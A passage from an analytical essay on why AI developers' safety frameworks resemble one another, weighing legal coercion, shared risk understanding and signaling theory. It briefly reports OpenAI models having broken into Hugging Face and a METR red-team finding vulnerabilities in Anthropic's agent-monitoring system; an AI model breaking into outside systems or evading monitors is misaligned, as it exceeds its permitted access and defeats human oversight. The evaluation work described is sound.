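Anthropic's two frameworks are a good test of coercion because the same company wrote both and a statute requires only one of them. Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework closely matches that statute, SB 53. The dangers listed in the statute are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by models acting without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. Anthropic lists the same kinds of weapons, cyber offense, and AI sabotage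 and loss of control. It also describes capability tiers, safeguards, model weight protection and incident response, all of which the statute requires in some form.

The voluntary policy has a different list. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, which the compliance framework covers. It does have one for automated AI research, which is not listed in SB 53 or in Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework. This fits the prediction of coercive isomorphism that a company will write about whatever the law lists and little else. It is probably the clearest sign in the frameworks that law has shaped their content, though the summary may omit parts of the full document.

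Having two documents also affects which promises the state can enforce. Anthropic has argued that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" when competition gets tougher. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, the company openly dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, which was in its voluntary policy. SB 53 may discourage quiet revisions, but a developer can weaken even its compliance framework if it explains the change.

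A cynical reading is that Anthropic put only the minimum in the document the attorney general can enforce, so that its other commitments would stay unenforceable. But a company that risked a penalty for every ambitious promise would make fewer of them, and a voluntary policy lets it promise more than the law requires. Either way, the compliance document is now the first place to look for what a developer has to do.

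### Meta's refusal and xAI's half signature

In July 2025 Meta said it would not sign the EU code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected strongly to the copyright rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code.

The code's pressure does not seem to explain what frameworks contain, because signatories' frameworks are not, on the whole, fuller than that of Meta, which did not sign. Meta's framework has all nine of METR's elements and had the third-highest score from Stelling and colleagues. Cohere signed everything, yet its framework has four elements and has not changed since February 2025. Mistral accepted a code that requires a framework but still had no full public one in July 2026.

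This is only weak evidence against the code as an explanation. Meta wrote its framework under the Seoul pledge, five months before the code existed. The safety chapter may not apply to Cohere if its models fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Signatories can also satisfy the code by sending a document to the AI Office, so their public frameworks don't necessarily show everything they have written.

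Meta's refusal to sign also didn't exempt it from the law, because the AI Office can demand documents from any company that sells a covered model in Europe. Meta rewrote its framework in April 2026, when SB 53 was in force and European enforcement was four months away, and dropped its promise not to release a "high" risk model. Neither regime required it to keep that promise. xAI revised its framework on 30 June, even closer to the start of European enforcement. Legal deadlines may explain the timing of both revisions, but Meta's revision shows that a framework rewritten under legal pressure can become weaker.

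xAI's choice is easier to interpret. It had already published a framework and would have to address catastrophic risk under the Act anyway, so the safety chapter cost it relatively little. The copyright chapter could have restricted the data it trains on. Companies seem readiest to accept pressure to do roughly what they already do.

Harmful manipulation is a better test of the European code's influence, because the code lists it and none of the American bills that CSIS compared does. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and did not restore it when it signed the code. Anthropic also signed, but neither the thresholds in its voluntary policy nor its summary of the compliance framework includes manipulation. Of the three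 leading developers, only Google DeepMind moved towards the European list in its main public document, and it might have done so without the code, since it had studied manipulation before.

### When lawmakers copy companies

Governments have put pressure on companies, but much of what governments asked for had first come from companies. Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, and CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came out of negotiations with AI firms in the preceding weeks. A company that later wrote a framework to honor the pledge was therefore, to some extent, copying Anthropic and OpenAI through two governments. This makes coercion and imitation hard to separate, even in principle.

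In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators described publishing a framework as a best practice that major developers had already established. They objected that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic likewise described the law as formalizing practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow".

CSIS found the same pattern across the states. The bills that became law "mirror industrial practice", and the more demanding ones failed. California's earlier bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the later state bills that CSIS examined contains the shutdown requirement. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it.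 New York's first draft also required outside evaluation, but fierce opposition led to the requirement's removal.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, called this kind of circularity legal endogeneity. She spent decades studying how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers and their personnel managers adopted visible signs of good faith, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. As these became normal, judges began to treat them as evidence of compliance, so the regulated organizations had helped decide what the law meant.

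*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), by Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, traces this process in grievance procedures. Personnel managers promoted the procedures as protection against lawsuits when court rulings offered little support for that claim. Courts later accepted this argument more readily. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims by showing, in part, that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, examined federal discrimination cases from the 1960s to the 1990s and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures, often without asking whether they worked.

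The worry for AI is that a regulator or court will one day infer from a well-organized framework that the company was careful. SB 53 leaves room for this because it requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The industry's own idea of good practice, including anything members agree on through the Frontier Model Forum, could therefore help determine what the statute requires.

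The parallel is loose in that Edelman's employers were interpreting a vague law that already existed, whereas AI developers had their frameworks before legislators wrote them into statutes. No court has yet had to decide whether a framework was good enough, and Edelman found the most deference at that stage.

There is a respectable case for writing laws this way. Legislators in 2025 knew much less about testing AI models than developers did, and a detailed rule could have been obsolete within a year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a solution. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The evidence can then inform stricter rules later. Companies are also able to follow a law based on existing practice, and such a law requires careless developers to do at least some of what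 careful ones do voluntarily.

The strength of this reply depends on experience with the frameworks, which so far shows that companies can work with them, but not that they prevent disasters. Building regulations also often codify what good builders already do, but people wrote them after seeing many buildings stand or fall. The reply also depends on government being able to check, and a 36-person unit in Brussels is a modest start. Singer and colleagues' argument is fairly persuasive for SB 53 as a first step, but much less so if legislators don't intend to go further.

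The laws may resemble company policy because developers supplied the ideas or because they blocked the alternatives, and CSIS's evidence doesn't show which. Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law while state legislators were debating theirs, and meant it to inform them. Like SB 53, the proposal included public frameworks, reports on new models, protection for whistleblowers, a ban on lying about compliance and an exemption for small developers. The fights over audits and shutdowns look more like blocking. Illinois doesn't fit either explanation well, since it kept compulsory outside evaluation after California and New York had dropped it.

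CSIS prefers to call the process coevolution, in which the same few people and companies worked on several sets of rules at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of another of the code's working groups and cowrote the California report that preceded SB 53. Of the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. If the same experts advise the companies and draft the rules, their influence may explain why a framework matches the law as much as the threat of a fine does.

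### The pledges of 2026

New pledges have kept appearing alongside the laws. The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. The ten principles include human control, fairness, care for the environment and "prudence at the frontier". The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim is not to prescribe a system of regulation.

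The status of the principles is unclear. The foundation lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that took part. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls several of the same companies signatories and says nobody has clarified whether the principles bind them. Principles this general are easy to agree to and give a company little reason to change its framework.

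The White House commitment of September 2026 is more specific. Each of the six companies that signed it promised internal controls, outside audits, and a board committee to review the auditors' findings. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the signed text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" in time. Codifying them would repeat the path from the Seoul commitments to SB 53.

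Meta signed this agreement after refusing to sign the European code. The White House agreement had no regulator and no fine, and it came from a government with considerable power over Meta's business. It also involves external auditing, which industry opposition had helped to keep out of the New York law. Companies may find an audit more acceptable when they choose the auditor and no statute gives the findings legal force.

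The commitment originally had no dates. In December the administration's AI task force agreed on some dates with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

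If these deadlines work as the Paris one did, most of the six companies will announce an auditor in the last days of December, and they will vary widely in what they let the auditor see.

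## Agreement about the risks as an explanation

A deadline can explain why a company published its framework in a particular week, but not why it chose the content it did. The developers may have made similar choices because they were building similar models, saw similar test results and drew the same sensible conclusions. Bridges look alike for this sort of reason, and their similarity needs no sociological explanation.

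### From similar models to similar rules

The argument starts from the similarity of the leading developers' models. They are trained by similar methods, and an ability that appears in one usually appears in the others before long. Even the models that anyone can download were less than a year behind the leaders in late 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025). Developers also can't easily keep useful abilities while removing dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of skill in biological research, which could speed up drug discovery but also make weapons easier to develop.

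Similar models should produce similar test results, and to some extent they have. Bengio and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because their biological tests were inconclusive. All three reported tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. These measures cost money and can hinder legitimate biologists, so each company had some reason to hope that its model was harmless.

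The last step is the response. Ideally, a developer would calculate the chance of a catastrophe and compare it with an agreed limit, as the aviation industry does. Catastrophic failures of an aircraft must occur less than once per billion flight hours, as Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues note in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). That is

1,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours a year ≈ 114,155 years

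of continuous flight. Nobody can watch an aircraft for that long, but engineers can work from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

AI developers have no such failure rates, and attacks, unlike pump failures, are not random. A record without catastrophes is also little help in estimating the risk. If AI caused one catastrophe a year on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of three years passing without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

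Developers therefore need a substitute for a limit on risk. They could limit the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A threshold based on scenarios connects the model to actual harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and test. A capability threshold is a compromise because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power.

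A threshold also lets a developer plan for a danger before paying to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Developers face much the same dilemma, and promising to add particular safeguards if tests show that a model has a particular ability is a reasonable response. A competent team that had never read Anthropic's policy might well have come up with something like it.

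The timing fits this account poorly, though. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, more than a year and a half before it provisionally declared that a model had crossed its lower biological threshold. The rush of February 2025 also came before that declaration. There had been milder warnings. METR records that OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models a "medium" risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. But the early adopters agreed mainly on a forecast. It can be sensible to prepare for a risk before it appears, but a forecast is also easier than a test result to adopt from someone else.

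### The biological threshold

Agreement is clearest on biological risks. For its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum compared its six members' frameworks and found that they use slight variations of one core threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it makes people with limited scientific expertise significantly more able to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat than they would be with the other resources they could use.

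The Forum listed abilities that would suggest a model had reached this point, including expert-level scientific reasoning about possible threats, help with getting materials and equipment, help with design and release, and unsupervised biological research. Most of these correspond to obstacles an attacker would have to overcome, so the Forum seems to have derived its list from the problem itself. It also warned that information alone may not be enough, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

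Two developers outside the Forum have similar thresholds. Magic's refers to a non-expert, and G42's refers to a person with only introductory biology experience. G42 had help from SaferAI, but Magic published its policy ten months before the Forum's brief.

The companies fully agree only about unskilled attackers. The Forum acknowledged that the companies had not settled how much help is "significant", what to compare it with, or which combination of test results would be enough. *AI and Biological Risk Forecasting Key Capability Thresholds*, a post on an online forum, reports that Anthropic set the risk threshold in its uplift trial of Claude Opus 4 at a fivefold improvement or more, and that the research group Epoch AI found it unclear where the trial's thresholds came from.

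The choice of baseline shows how people can understand a problem in the same way and still answer it differently. Suppose a developer acts only if its model adds at least 10% to the existing risk, and ten models in a row each add 5%. None of them triggers any safeguards, but together they raise the risk by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

The Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline would reveal it, but could also hold a careful company to a standard that its rivals ignore. The Forum's members know about this trade-off and still chose different baselines. Anthropic's policy at the time of the brief used a fixed baseline, as OpenAI's does, while Amazon's and Meta's use moving baselines.

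Anthropic's handling of its Mythos and Fable 5 models in 2026 is better evidence of real concern. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, another forum post, reports that Anthropic concluded the models met its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Anthropic introduced protections against both, though a company that cared only about complying with its own framework could have done less.

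### Does agreement follow the evidence?

If developers learned from evidence, their frameworks should agree most about the dangers for which the evidence is strongest. The table lists four dangers, roughly in order from strongest to weakest evidence. The order is a judgment based largely on what Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026. The counts come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

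| Danger | Evidence by early 2026 | Western frameworks that cover it (of 10) | Agreement on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Malicious users, some linked to states, were already using AI tools | 10, counting Cohere's mention of malware | Weak, and Anthropic had no threshold |
| Biological weapons | Developers' tests could not rule out help to novices | 9 | Closest of the four |
| Persuasion and manipulation | In experiments, AI-written content could be as effective as human writing | 2 | Very few thresholds to compare |
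| Automated AI research | Mostly forecasts | 6 | Same idea, different numbers |

The number of frameworks that cover each danger fits the prediction fairly well, since only the last two rows are out of order. But 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four dangers would fit at least this well, so such a match would occur by chance one time in six.

The thresholds fit this explanation less well. Attackers were already using AI against computer systems, yet the three leading developers agreed less about cyberattacks than about biology, where the evidence came from tests. One defense of the explanation is that severity matters as well as evidence. The Forum says frameworks are most useful for dangers that go beyond what existing tools allow, could cause severe and widespread harm by a credible route, and could be sudden or irreversible. Most cyberattacks are not catastrophic, whereas nobody can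 recall a pathogen once it spreads.

Severity might also explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. According to Ziosi and colleagues, OpenAI considers only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion is usually slow, and people sometimes change their minds back. But Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation five months later, with access to much the same research. Evidence alone is unlikely to explain why the two companies moved in opposite directions. They probably disagreed about what counts as severe, or about what regulators would expect.

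In July 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for seven kinds of risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that most of the models had passed the early-warning line for persuasion, and that none had passed the lines for cyberattacks or automated AI research. The researchers set those lines themselves, so models may have passed the persuasion line because it was set low. Still, by their measure, models had come closest to being dangerous in persuasion, a risk that most Western frameworks leave out.

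Automated AI research is a problem for the prediction in the other direction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worried about it early, although the Forum said in 2025 that dangers from autonomous AI, including this one, were entirely novel and had no established methods of assessment. The three companies may have had good foresight, since their staff could see how much of their own work a model might take over. But these staff were also a small group in regular contact, and they might have formed the same expectation together.

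Expert attention is another possible explanation for the agreement on biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists five briefs specifically on AI and biology between December 2024 and July 2026. Its first report on managing cyber risks within the frameworks did not appear until February 2026, and no publication listed there has persuasion or automated AI research in its title. Experts may have focused on biology because the evidence was strongest there, or the companies may agree about biology because experts spent so long bringing them into agreement, and the order of events is consistent with both explanations.

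### Chinese frameworks

If the problem itself leads developers to the template, those outside the Western field should have arrived at it separately. China looks like a good test of this. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released a framework that is very close to the Western template apart from its color labels. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on release or further development.

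Zhang, Kodama and colleagues write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's about catastrophic risks and the measures they require. GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) likewise describes common rules as emerging independently in five capitals, including Abu Dhabi.

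The documents suggest much less independence from Western frameworks. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which introduced an approach the Shanghai laboratory now follows, presents the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" frameworks such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The laboratory's framework also recommends testing biological knowledge with two American benchmarks, one of which Anthropic had used to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet. G42, in Abu Dhabi, had SaferAI's help with its framework.

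Chinese regulators produced something quite different. A national standard of April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, including discrimination, unfair commercial practices and unreliable service. Companies must register many public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release. For emergencies, officials adapted China's existing four-phase system for disasters and epidemics, which covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues found that these rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and they recommended requiring safety frameworks to cover what the rules leave out.

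Chinese officials shared some of the underlying worries. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and its 2025 version covers catastrophic risk in more depth, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In September 2026, Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had again raised biological and loss-of-control risks. Chinese and Western officials may well have come to fear some of the same things independently, but it is harder to believe that they also invented thresholds tied to safeguards independently.

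Chinese companies are an even better test because they build the models. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but did not publish the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists frameworks for five Western companies and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek apparently had the same concern as the Western companies and ran similar tests, but if it has a policy, it has not published it. Shared concern about the risks therefore seems to explain why companies test their models more than why they publish frameworks.

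Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments but was one of the companies that missed the deadline. In November 2026 it published a framework written with Concordia, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which is more a guide for the field than a list of promises by Z.ai. It cites the Frontier Model Forum's work, Meta's current framework and OpenAI's research on how dangerous its open models could become, so it was not developed independently of them.

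Yet the framework also differs from the frameworks it was based on where Z.ai faces a different problem, as the common-problem explanation would predict. Z.ai publishes its models' weights, so it cannot monitor users, block an account or withdraw a model after release. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make after removing its safeguards. They want lower capability thresholds than a closed model would need, and they put more weight on filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because knowledge that a model never learned is hard to restore. They also allow the threshold to depend on how well society could withstand the harm.

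Z.ai had already acted on some of these ideas. When it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited dual-use risks and let vetted security partners test the model first. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai might have borrowed the method from Anthropic, which had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations four months earlier, but Z.ai's reason for using it was similar to Anthropic's.

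### Why the companies did not use existing standards

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had professional risk managers long before they had safety frameworks. They could also have used ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk of any kind, or ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. If the companies were only looking for a sensible way to manage the risks, it seems odd that they adopted a template from a young AI company and a small nonprofit.

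Safety frameworks did not have to depart far from conventional risk management. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) notes that the four basic components of a safety framework also appear in both ISO standards. Some of the resemblance among frameworks therefore comes from features common to any risk management document, not from AI safety concerns or Anthropic's influence.

Ziosi and colleagues compared the standards with five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their findings give the companies a good reason to want something new. The standards are abstract and were written for systems with a known purpose, whereas a frontier model can be used for a wide range of tasks. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. The frameworks also contain useful features that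 are rare in general standards, such as early signs of danger that trigger deeper testing, filters against misuse, and staged release.

The standards have strengths that the frameworks lack:

| Step | ISO standards | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A procedure for discovering them, including the limits of what is known | Mostly a list of dangers chosen in advance |
| Setting limits | Criteria linked to likelihood and severity, with reasons | Descriptions of abilities, often without reasons |
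| Analyzing risks | Several methods, leading to an estimate of risk | Mostly model tests, with no clear route from a score to a level of risk |
| Treating risks | A plan, followed by a check on the risk that remains | A list of safeguards, with less detail on how to apply them or judge the result |
| Resources | Enough people and money for the work | Unclear or absent in most |

The nature of the problem can explain some of these gaps. Nobody knows how to turn a model's score on a biology test into the probability of an attack, so the frameworks understandably omit such estimates. But a company does not need new science to define what it means by "risk", explain why it chose a threshold, or promise enough staff for the work. Large companies' risk departments know how to do this. If those departments had designed the frameworks around the problem, the frameworks would probably have kept more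 of these features.

A simple explanation is that the later frameworks imitated the early ones, which lacked these features. The companies might also have kept the ordinary procedures in other policies. The Forum describes the frameworks as covering the most severe risks, in addition to broader risk management. This is a fair defense of omitting a budget, but a weaker defense of omitting the reason for a threshold, because that reason should appear with the threshold.

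The comparison covers only published documents, and several of its authors work for SaferAI or on standards, so they may be more inclined than most to see what standards could add. They still treated the frameworks fairly. Microsoft's framework is a partial exception to the pattern. It assesses risk both before and after applying safeguards, as the safety standards recommend, and weighs the remaining risk against a model's benefits. Microsoft seems to have kept some of its older practices when it adopted the template.

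### Learning from the same people

The developers' shared understanding could still be correct and sincere. Most doctors wash their hands because a teacher told them to and their colleagues do it. Very few have repeated the original research, but the practice works and they understand why. A developer could learn from Anthropic or METR that biological misuse is a serious danger, check the reasoning, and sincerely agree. Its framework would be both a product of imitation or shared experts and a response to a real problem.

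The Frontier Model Forum does this teaching deliberately through its *AI-Bio Workstream*, which aims to develop "shared understandings" of biological threats, tests and safeguards, along with common thresholds. The contacts also extend to China. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia and Stephen Casper of MIT both helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and commented on the framework by Tse and colleagues. Tse and colleagues cite that report as evidence of a scientific consensus.

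The route matters for how much confidence the agreement deserves. Suppose that n developers each judge whether a safeguard is adequate, and that the errors in any two of their judgments have a correlation of r. Their average judgment is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent developers. With ten developers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but ten companies that read the same papers, use the same benchmarks and consult the same specialists are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Their agreement about biological risk could be well founded and still be worth much less than ten separate opinions.

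One way to distinguish learning from conformity is to look at how a developer responds when the evidence changes. Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it restricted Mythos Preview, and Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 three months before publishing its framework. Both companies responded to a danger although no published threshold required them to. Agreement about the risks therefore seems to explain some of the developers' precautions better than it explains why their documents are so similar.

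## Publishing a framework as a signal

A developer may also publish a framework to make a good impression. Customers, governments and job applicants want to know which AI companies are careful, but they can see very little of what happens inside them. A careful company therefore has reason to look for a costly signal, an action it can take that a careless company would find too burdensome to copy.

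### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signaling in 1973 with an example from the job market. Employers can't observe an applicant's productivity, but they can observe the applicant's education. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. Each unit of education costs the more productive workers 0.5 and the less productive workers 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education then raises a worker's pay by 1, which is more than the 0.75 it costs a more productive worker but less than the 1.5 it costs a less productive one. Only the more productive workers get it, so employers find that educated workers are more productive, even if the education taught them nothing.

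Education works as a signal only if it costs some workers more than others. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it, and employers could no longer use it to tell workers apart.

Suppose a careful and a careless AI developer would each gain a benefit B from looking responsible. If the burden of publishing a framework is less than B for the careful developer and more than B for the careless one, only the careful one publishes, and outsiders can treat a framework as a sign of care. If the burden is less than B for both, both publish, and outsiders can't tell from the frameworks' existence which developer is careful.

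There are also cases in between, because some careless developers will find it cheaper to publish than others. Suppose outsiders start with a 40% belief that any given developer is careful, and that all the careful ones publish. If a share q of the careless ones publish too, the chance that a developer with a framework is careful is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

If every careless developer publishes, the belief stays at 40%. If a quarter of them do, it rises to 0.4/0.55, or about 73%. If none do, it rises to 100%.

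The denominator of that fraction is the share of all developers that publish, so a framework is weaker evidence when more developers have one. Ten of the thirteen Western companies that signed the Seoul commitments published a framework. On the same assumptions, a framework from one of those ten would raise the belief only to 0.4 ÷ (10/13), or 52%. Anthropic's first policy could have been more informative, because no other company had one in September 2023.

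The model also implies that every signatory without a framework is careless. That is too harsh on a company like Inflection, which had lost most of its staff.

### When everyone has to publish

Once a law such as SB 53 makes publication compulsory, q becomes 1 for the companies it covers, and the belief falls back to 40%. The law may still be useful, because legislators wanted careless developers to have frameworks, which is a different aim from helping the public identify those developers.

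When publication is compulsory, publishing a framework can't show that a developer is careful, but making precise commitments in it can. If breaking a published promise can lead to a penalty, a careless developer has more reason than a careful one to keep its promises vague.

Promises in Anthropic's voluntary policy that go beyond the law can distinguish it from other companies, but Anthropic can withdraw them with less serious consequences than it would face for abandoning promises the law enforces.

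### Calculation and habit

Signaling is deliberate in that managers choose a signal with an audience in mind and weigh its drawbacks against its expected benefits. Isomorphism doesn't require this calculation. Managers may publish a framework because serious AI companies have one, much as they would publish a privacy policy, without anyone asking what the company gains.

The two motives can produce the same document, but they give companies different incentives. A careful company that wants to signal has to stand out, since it gains only if outsiders can distinguish it from careless ones, whereas a company that wants acceptance is better off fitting in. If nobody read its framework any more, a company that was signaling would probably let it lapse, but one that took the framework for granted would go on updating it.

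Developers seem unlikely to have taken frameworks for granted by February 2025, because the first one was only seventeen months old and most of the companies that published that month had promised to do so by a deadline. Five of the twelve developers have never revised their first version, which could mean that their aim was simply to publish one, or that they neglected it afterward.

### Does fitting in pay?

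Both accounts assume that a company gains something by adopting the expected form. In a 1996 paper, David Deephouse tested this on commercial banks in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. He measured how closely each bank's strategy, meaning how it spread its money across different kinds of assets, matched that of the other banks. Banks with more typical strategies had more legitimacy with both regulators and the media, even after he controlled for age, size and performance.

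Bank regulators may have had good reason to prefer typical banks, since an unusual portfolio can be risky. Deephouse's result therefore shows that conformity and approval went together, but not that regulators approved of conformity for its own sake. Similarly, a government official who trusts an AI developer that has the usual kind of framework may be rewarding conformity, or may think the usual framework is good.

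In a 2009 meta-analysis of 144 studies, Pursey Heugens and Michel Lander found that conformity was associated with better symbolic performance, such as reputation, and better substantive performance, such as profit. This is more encouraging than the hospital study by Westphal and colleagues, in which late adopters of quality programs gained legitimacy but not efficiency.

The meta-analysis supports the assumption that B is greater than zero. It provides much less evidence about safety, because substantive performance in these studies mostly meant results that benefit the organization itself. A safety framework is supposed to protect other people, but a company could profit from having one without protecting anybody.

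### Cheap promises and expensive ones

If developers publish mainly to look responsible, the least demanding elements should be the most common. METR's table of nine elements partly supports this. All the Western frameworks include update procedures and accountability, but not all include halting conditions. However, they all include model weight security too, and good security against professional hackers is expensive.

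That exception is less puzzling if we consider the burden of making a promise separately from the burden of keeping it. The ratings in this table are rough judgments about a typical provision.

| Element | Western frameworks (of 10) | Cost of promising | Cost of doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the framework | 10 | Low | Low |
| Accountability | 10 | Low | Low to moderate |
| Deployment safeguards | 10 | Low if vague | Moderate to high |
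| Model weight security | 10 | Low if vague | High |
| Capability thresholds | 8 | Moderate, since critics can quote them | Low until a model crosses one |
| Testing schedule | 7 | Moderate, since a missed test is easy to spot | Moderate |
| Halting deployment | 7 | High if the condition is clear | Very high, but only if the condition arises |
| Halting development | 7 | High if the condition is clear | Very high, but only if the condition arises |
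| Bringing out full abilities in tests | 6 | Low | Moderate |

How much a promise binds a company fits the counts better than how hard the promise is to carry out. A company can mention weight security without naming a standard, as xAI did. It is harder to write a halting condition that commits the company to nothing, though NVIDIA came close. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easy to decide that an element isn't very binding after seeing that every company has it.

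Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for weight security. Stolen weights would give a competitor a model that may have been very expensive to train, so even a developer with no interest in public safety would want to protect them. Spending on weight security therefore doesn't signal that a developer cares about safety.

The last row doesn't fit the signaling explanation. The promise to bring out a model's full abilities is the rarest element, even though a company could make it in a single sentence and few outsiders would check. Shared experts explain this better, because whether a company makes the promise closely matches whether it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

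An invented example shows why the two costs matter. Looking responsible is worth $50 million to a careless developer. Writing a framework costs it $1 million, and keeping the promises would cost another $200 million. If nobody checks, it will publish the framework, ignore the promises and come out $49 million ahead. Now suppose that exposure would cost the company $500 million in lost business, and that the chance of exposure is p. Publishing is a bad bet only if

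$1 million + p × $500 million > $50 million

which means that p must be greater than about 10%. A framework can therefore be a costly signal if outsiders have a reasonable chance of catching a company that ignores it. Without that chance, the cost of keeping the promises is irrelevant, because a careless company never intends to pay it.

Developers have been cautious about promising external evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes frameworks in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind offer it "as appropriate" and OpenAI offers it "when available and feasible", which leaves the decision to each company.

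### Letting assessors inside

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside assessors work inside the company. In what Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and drug factories. Most earlier evaluators of AI models had only sent questions to a model from outside, which reveals little about how a company uses or monitors the model internally.

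Two short trials came first. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The two nonprofits could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

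Charnock and colleagues list three drawbacks for a developer of giving evaluators access: evaluators may see trade secrets, they may discover something embarrassing or legally awkward, and they take up staff time. Only the second can distinguish a careful company from a careless one, because a careless company has more for evaluators to find. The other two affect both kinds of company about equally.

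Suppose again that looking responsible is worth $50 million and a damaging report would cost $500 million. Hosting assessors costs $10 million in staff time. Assessors have a 5% chance of finding something damaging at a careful company and a 40% chance at a careless one.

- The careful company expects to pay $10 million + 5% × $500 million = $35 million, so it invites them.
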